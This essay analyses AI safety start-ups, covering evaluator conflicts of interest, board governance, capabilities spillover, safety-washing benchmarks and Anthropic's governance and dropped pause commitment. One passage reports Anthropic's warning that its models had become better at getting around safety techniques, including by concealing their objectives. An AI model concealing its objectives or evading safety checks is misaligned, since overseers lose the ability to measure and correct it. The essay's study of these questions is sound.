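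Payment from developers would add to the pressure on evaluators. If an evaluator earned 40 percent of its revenue from one developer, anyone writing a critical report about that developer would know that colleagues might lose their jobs over it. Transluce avoids this by taking no money from OpenAI except to cover computing and equipment.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns some of Goodfire's shares, and OpenAI has considered buying the whole company. Anthropic's stake could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, while a possible sale could make it too gentle, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such rules work fairly well for a person who wants to change jobs, but they are harder to apply to a company whose owners have all just learned what OpenAI might pay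 for it.

### What the law and the board can enforce

Ho recommended public benefit status, and Apollo adopted it, but it offers less protection than the name suggests. In Delaware, where most US start-ups with venture capital incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. People harmed by an unsafe model and donors who paid for the early research can't sue on these grounds. Courts also give directors wide discretion if they made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it.

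The law is more useful to directors who already want to put the mission first. When the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell it for cash, they generally have to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to accept a lower offer from a buyer they trust.

Apollo added "mission seats" to its board to ensure that at least one director is independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of everything else. One of the three board seats is a mission seat now, and two will be when the board grows to six. Either way, the mission directors have a third of the votes, so the other directors can outvote them unless Apollo gives them a veto or another special power. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

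Investors can also have a lot of influence without a majority on the board. A start-up that spends more than it earns has to raise money again every year or two, and if its current investors don't join the next round, new ones will wonder why. Suppose the mission director persuades Apollo's board to turn down a bank that wants its chatbots tested, so that researchers can keep studying scheming. If Apollo has ten months of cash left and its investors won't provide more, the board will soon face the same decision with fewer options. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it agreed to reinstate him within days.

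For this reason, Apollo's choice of investors probably protects it more than its mission seats do, at least for now. The protection will weaken if Apollo grows as Goodfire has, because large funding rounds usually need ordinary investors, and each new round shrinks the early investors' share.

A mission director who loses a vote can still resign and say why. Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. Other directors would therefore have good reason to believe him if he threatened to resign and speak out, but the same threat would be less convincing from a successor who had never taken that kind of risk.

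## How safety companies can speed up AI or make it look safer than it is

A safety company can keep to its mission and still do harm. Its techniques may make models more powerful as well as safer. Its products may fix the problems that kept businesses from using AI, and so draw more investment into the field. It may decide to build frontier models itself. Or it may make AI look safer than it is, so that people take risks they would otherwise avoid.

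Ho expected safety to advance alongside capabilities because the two are so hard to separate, and the history of chatbots supports this view. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they preferred. Alignment researchers developed the method to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged a debate about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and argued that it was, since some of its later safety work would have been impossible without it. That can be true even if RLHF also did a lot to start the AI boom.

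### What Christiano said about agents

Ho relied on Paul Christiano's argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that speeding up agents was neutral or perhaps positive. Christiano had in mind agents that broke a task into steps a person could read and understand. He thought a well-designed agent could also reach a given level of ability with a weaker, less worrying model inside it. And he feared an "overhang": if developers neglected agents while the underlying models grew stronger, a small investment could later make AI suddenly much more powerful.

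Christiano roughly estimated that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, later progress would slow by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He valued a day of safety work with very powerful systems to study at about two days of work now, so the extra half day later would make up for the day lost. But he was open to a later delay of anywhere from zero to 0.9 days, which would make the result anything from a clear loss to a clear gain.

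Ho read Christiano a little generously. Christiano was mainly defending the publication of information about what models can do. He was hesitant about speeding up agents as a way to improve safety and would "strongly discourage" anyone from pursuing it, partly because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

Later developments have weakened the part about readable steps. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that developers would instead train agents end to end in complicated environments, rewarding success and letting the model find its own methods. He thought this was among the worst ways AI could develop for alignment. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference. Frontier developers now rely heavily on this training, and other companies sell them the environments.

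### Who buys data and environments

Two of Ho's ideas have become businesses, though most of the customers are not paying for safety. One was expert data labelling. Mercor, which began in recruiting as Ho did, finds doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade examples for AI developers. Investors valued it at $10 billion in late 2025. Surge AI, which sells similar work, passed $1 billion a year in revenue without taking venture capital. Some of this data makes models safer, but much of it trains them to do the experts' jobs.

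Ho's test environments for agents also came to be used for training. Such an environment contains a task, the tools to do it and a way of scoring the result. With little change to the product, a developer can go from running it once as a test to running it thousands of times and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Mechanize, whose founders came from the research group Epoch AI, sells environments to AI developers for training, and its declared aim is to automate all work.

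None of these firms presents itself mainly as a safety company, so they are not examples of safety founders drifting away from safety. But a founder who had started either business for Ho's reasons would probably have had the same customers, who wanted better models and had a lot of money to spend on them.

### How much a small company adds

In its 2024 post *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, which Ho gave feedback on, AE Studio argued that the harm from a small company would be "functionally negligible" because so many people were already working on capabilities. Kidd later gave the same reason. Safety companies might also attract investors and engineers who would otherwise have gone to companies that ignored alignment.

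AE Studio had also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed with the statement that people should not do alignment research that has "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. But almost any useful research has some probability of doing so, and respondents could disagree with the statement while still opposing a project that was likely to advance capabilities a lot. The respondents also did alignment research for a living, so such a rule could have restricted their own work.

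One of the post's co-authors went further in a comment, estimating that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5 percent while probably halving safety progress. At 95 percent of the usual speed, ten years of capabilities progress would take about ten and a half years. In that time, safety researchers working at half speed would do a little over five years' worth of work, instead of the ten they would have done without restraint. If those estimates are right, restraint sets safety back much more than it helps.

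The co-author conceded that the numbers had probably been different in the past and are hard to estimate. The halving is the more doubtful figure, because it is right only if half of all safety progress comes from work that cautious people would give up. Plenty of useful work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, doesn't seem to be work they would give up.

Some arithmetic shows both the strength and the weakness of AE Studio's argument. Suppose the world spends $100 million on safety and $25 billion on capabilities, the 1 to 250 ratio that BlueDot cited. A new company then spends $10 million, of which $1 million serves safety and $9 million makes AI more capable. Safety spending rises by 1 percent and capabilities spending by less than 0.04 percent. The company raises safety's share of total spending as long as more than 1/251 of its own spending, or about 0.4 percent, serves safety.

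That standard is suspiciously low, because a company could spend 99 percent of its budget on capabilities and still meet it. A frontier developer with a modest safety team could also meet it.

The calculation is flawed partly because it treats all capabilities spending as equally powerful. If the new company finds a trick that makes training 1 percent more efficient, and every developer adopts it, the effect is like adding $250 million to capabilities spending. Capabilities then grow by at least as large a percentage as safety, which cancels the improvement in safety's share. The calculation also assumes that the money is additional and that the part labelled "safety" actually improves safety.

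Its biggest assumption is that only the ratio matters. If the danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, a company that speeds up both sides leaves less time to find out. Governments need that time too, and extra safety research doesn't replace it.

### Products that make AI easier to use

The calculation also leaves out how customers respond. If Ho's framework for restricting agents led businesses to trust them, AI sales would rise, and some of the revenue would fund stronger models. With the same invented figures, a company that spends $1 million on safety could cause up to $250 million in extra capabilities spending without lowering safety's share of the total. Few start-ups will cause anywhere near that much, but a framework that became standard across banking might.

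Some critics of safety companies go further, arguing that AI's mistakes are an important brake on its development. When alignment improves, they argue, developers can race harder at the same level of risk. Defenders reply that developers race for money and national security, and would do so with or without better alignment. That may be true of developers, but customers hold back when a product is unreliable, as Ho observed, and their spending funds the race.

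### Which companies do the harm

Mechanize's launch in 2025 set off an argument among people worried about AI risk. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, complained of constant "whiplash" from the advice. People told founders of evals companies that they would be doing the big developers' work for them and safety-washing those developers, and told anyone automating research that it was just capabilities work.

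One commenter wrote that, as far as they could tell, every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative. The commenter soon narrowed this claim to generalist frontier companies, and said that companies with useful, narrow products and almost no chance of hastening human-level AI were probably net positive. The narrower claim is far easier to defend, and it doesn't apply to most of Ho's list.

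Habryka explained why safety founders might be especially prone to doing harm. He thought almost all start-ups were good for the world, even if they had nothing to do with safety. The exceptions were the very few that bet on creating very powerful AI or on having AI speed up research and development. People worried about AI risk took those possibilities seriously before most investors did, which gives them an advantage there. A founder from that community who looks for profit will therefore often find it in the kinds of companies Habryka considered harmful.

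A red-teaming company looks fine by Habryka's test. A company that automates safety research is harder to judge, since a system that can run safety experiments can probably run other experiments too. Coordinal had been moving towards non-profit status, though it was still considering whether a for-profit could bring more money into safety.

### False reassurance

A company can also do harm without advancing capabilities if it persuades people that a danger has gone away. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues studied how this can happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of ability into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it.

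Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, each had a correlation of around 80 percent with general capability, where 100 percent would mean the two scores ranked the models identically. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. More capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful conduct in text-based games.

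A developer could therefore train a stronger model and present its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety. The improvement might be real, but it would have come with the next model anyway, so a safety company that takes credit for it has added nothing.

Ren and another group of colleagues followed this in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models had more knowledge but were not more honest. A company whose product improved an honesty score like this would have a much better claim to have made AI safer.

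When an evals company's test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and the developer can cite the result in a press release either way. Stronger models may make this problem worse. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

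AE Studio expected much more safety-washing as AI grew, from non-profits and governments as well as companies. It advised competing with the pretenders rather than complaining about their incentives, which works only if buyers can tell real safety work from pretense. In the 2025 thread, one commenter called anything that improves interpretability a "no brainer", as long as it provably did so and didn't just make people think it had. Few customers can check such a proof, and some would prefer not to check it.

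### Anthropic's early promises

Ho named Anthropic as his model of an organisation with safety at its core. In 2023, it was the best example of a company trying to work at the frontier of AI without advancing it. Anthropic said it needed frontier models because the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

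A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the AI race but not lead it, to avoid speeding it up. Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, found the company's account unpersuasive because it did not address incentives. He argued that the founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained how they would resist it.

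By November 2026 Anthropic had stopped holding back on speed and was at the frontier, with Claude Fable 5.2 among the strongest models available to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic is therefore betting on both powerful AI and automated research, the two things Habryka had warned about.

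Anthropic also changed its scaling policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The rest of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, outside reviews and recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering documents that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own.

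Anthropic justified dropping the pause much as Ho and AE Studio justified accepting spillover, by arguing that others will push ahead regardless. A start-up with thirty staff can truthfully say this, but Anthropic is one of the few companies whose pace rivals have to match, so its own decisions are part of the competition it cites.

### Who can stop Anthropic

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its purpose under pressure. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company gave its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According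 to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement that governs the trust was not public in October.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) could not find a clear statement in the prospectus of who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The trust also does not seem to have chosen its directors mainly for their knowledge of AI risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be excellent directors, but they will rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to learn what the models can do.

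In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss expects arrangements like this to generally disappoint, because outside guardians often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors, even when they formally have control. Apollo's mission directors could be in the same position.

### Two verdicts on Anthropic

Anthropic's supporters can point to much in its favor. The company has published work on interpretability and on training models to follow written principles, some of it on models that few outsiders could have studied. Competition may still limit what developers publish. Daniel Tan, in *Writing*, suspects that they withhold alignment research that would reveal how they train their models. GovAI says policies like Anthropic's provided a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In October 2026, Anthropic also gave six people from METR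 access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports.

Anthropic has also accepted harm to its business to uphold a principle, which a firm that cared only about revenue probably would not have done. It refused to grant the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

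The favourable view of Anthropic is that somebody was going to build these models, and it is better to have a developer at the frontier that funds safety research, supports regulation and sometimes says no. The unfavourable view is that Anthropic gave OpenAI and Google another strong competitor, and made the race faster and more respectable. Choosing between these views means guessing how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, and whether the laws would have passed anyway. It is easier to judge that Anthropic has sped up capabilities progress, which it said it did not want to do.

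That should worry anyone who plans to found another frontier developer with good intentions, but it is weak evidence about a company that makes a testing tool. Anthropic's computing commitments are nearly four thousand times what Goodfire has raised, and Anthropic's customers pay for general ability, so it earns its revenue from work that speeds up AI. A toolmaker can earn money from models that other companies have already built. It may still leak a useful technique, as Goodfire might with its training methods, or drift towards whatever its customers want, but it can stay in business without winning a race to build more capable models. It would become much more like Anthropic if it decided that it needed its own frontier model to do its safety work properly.
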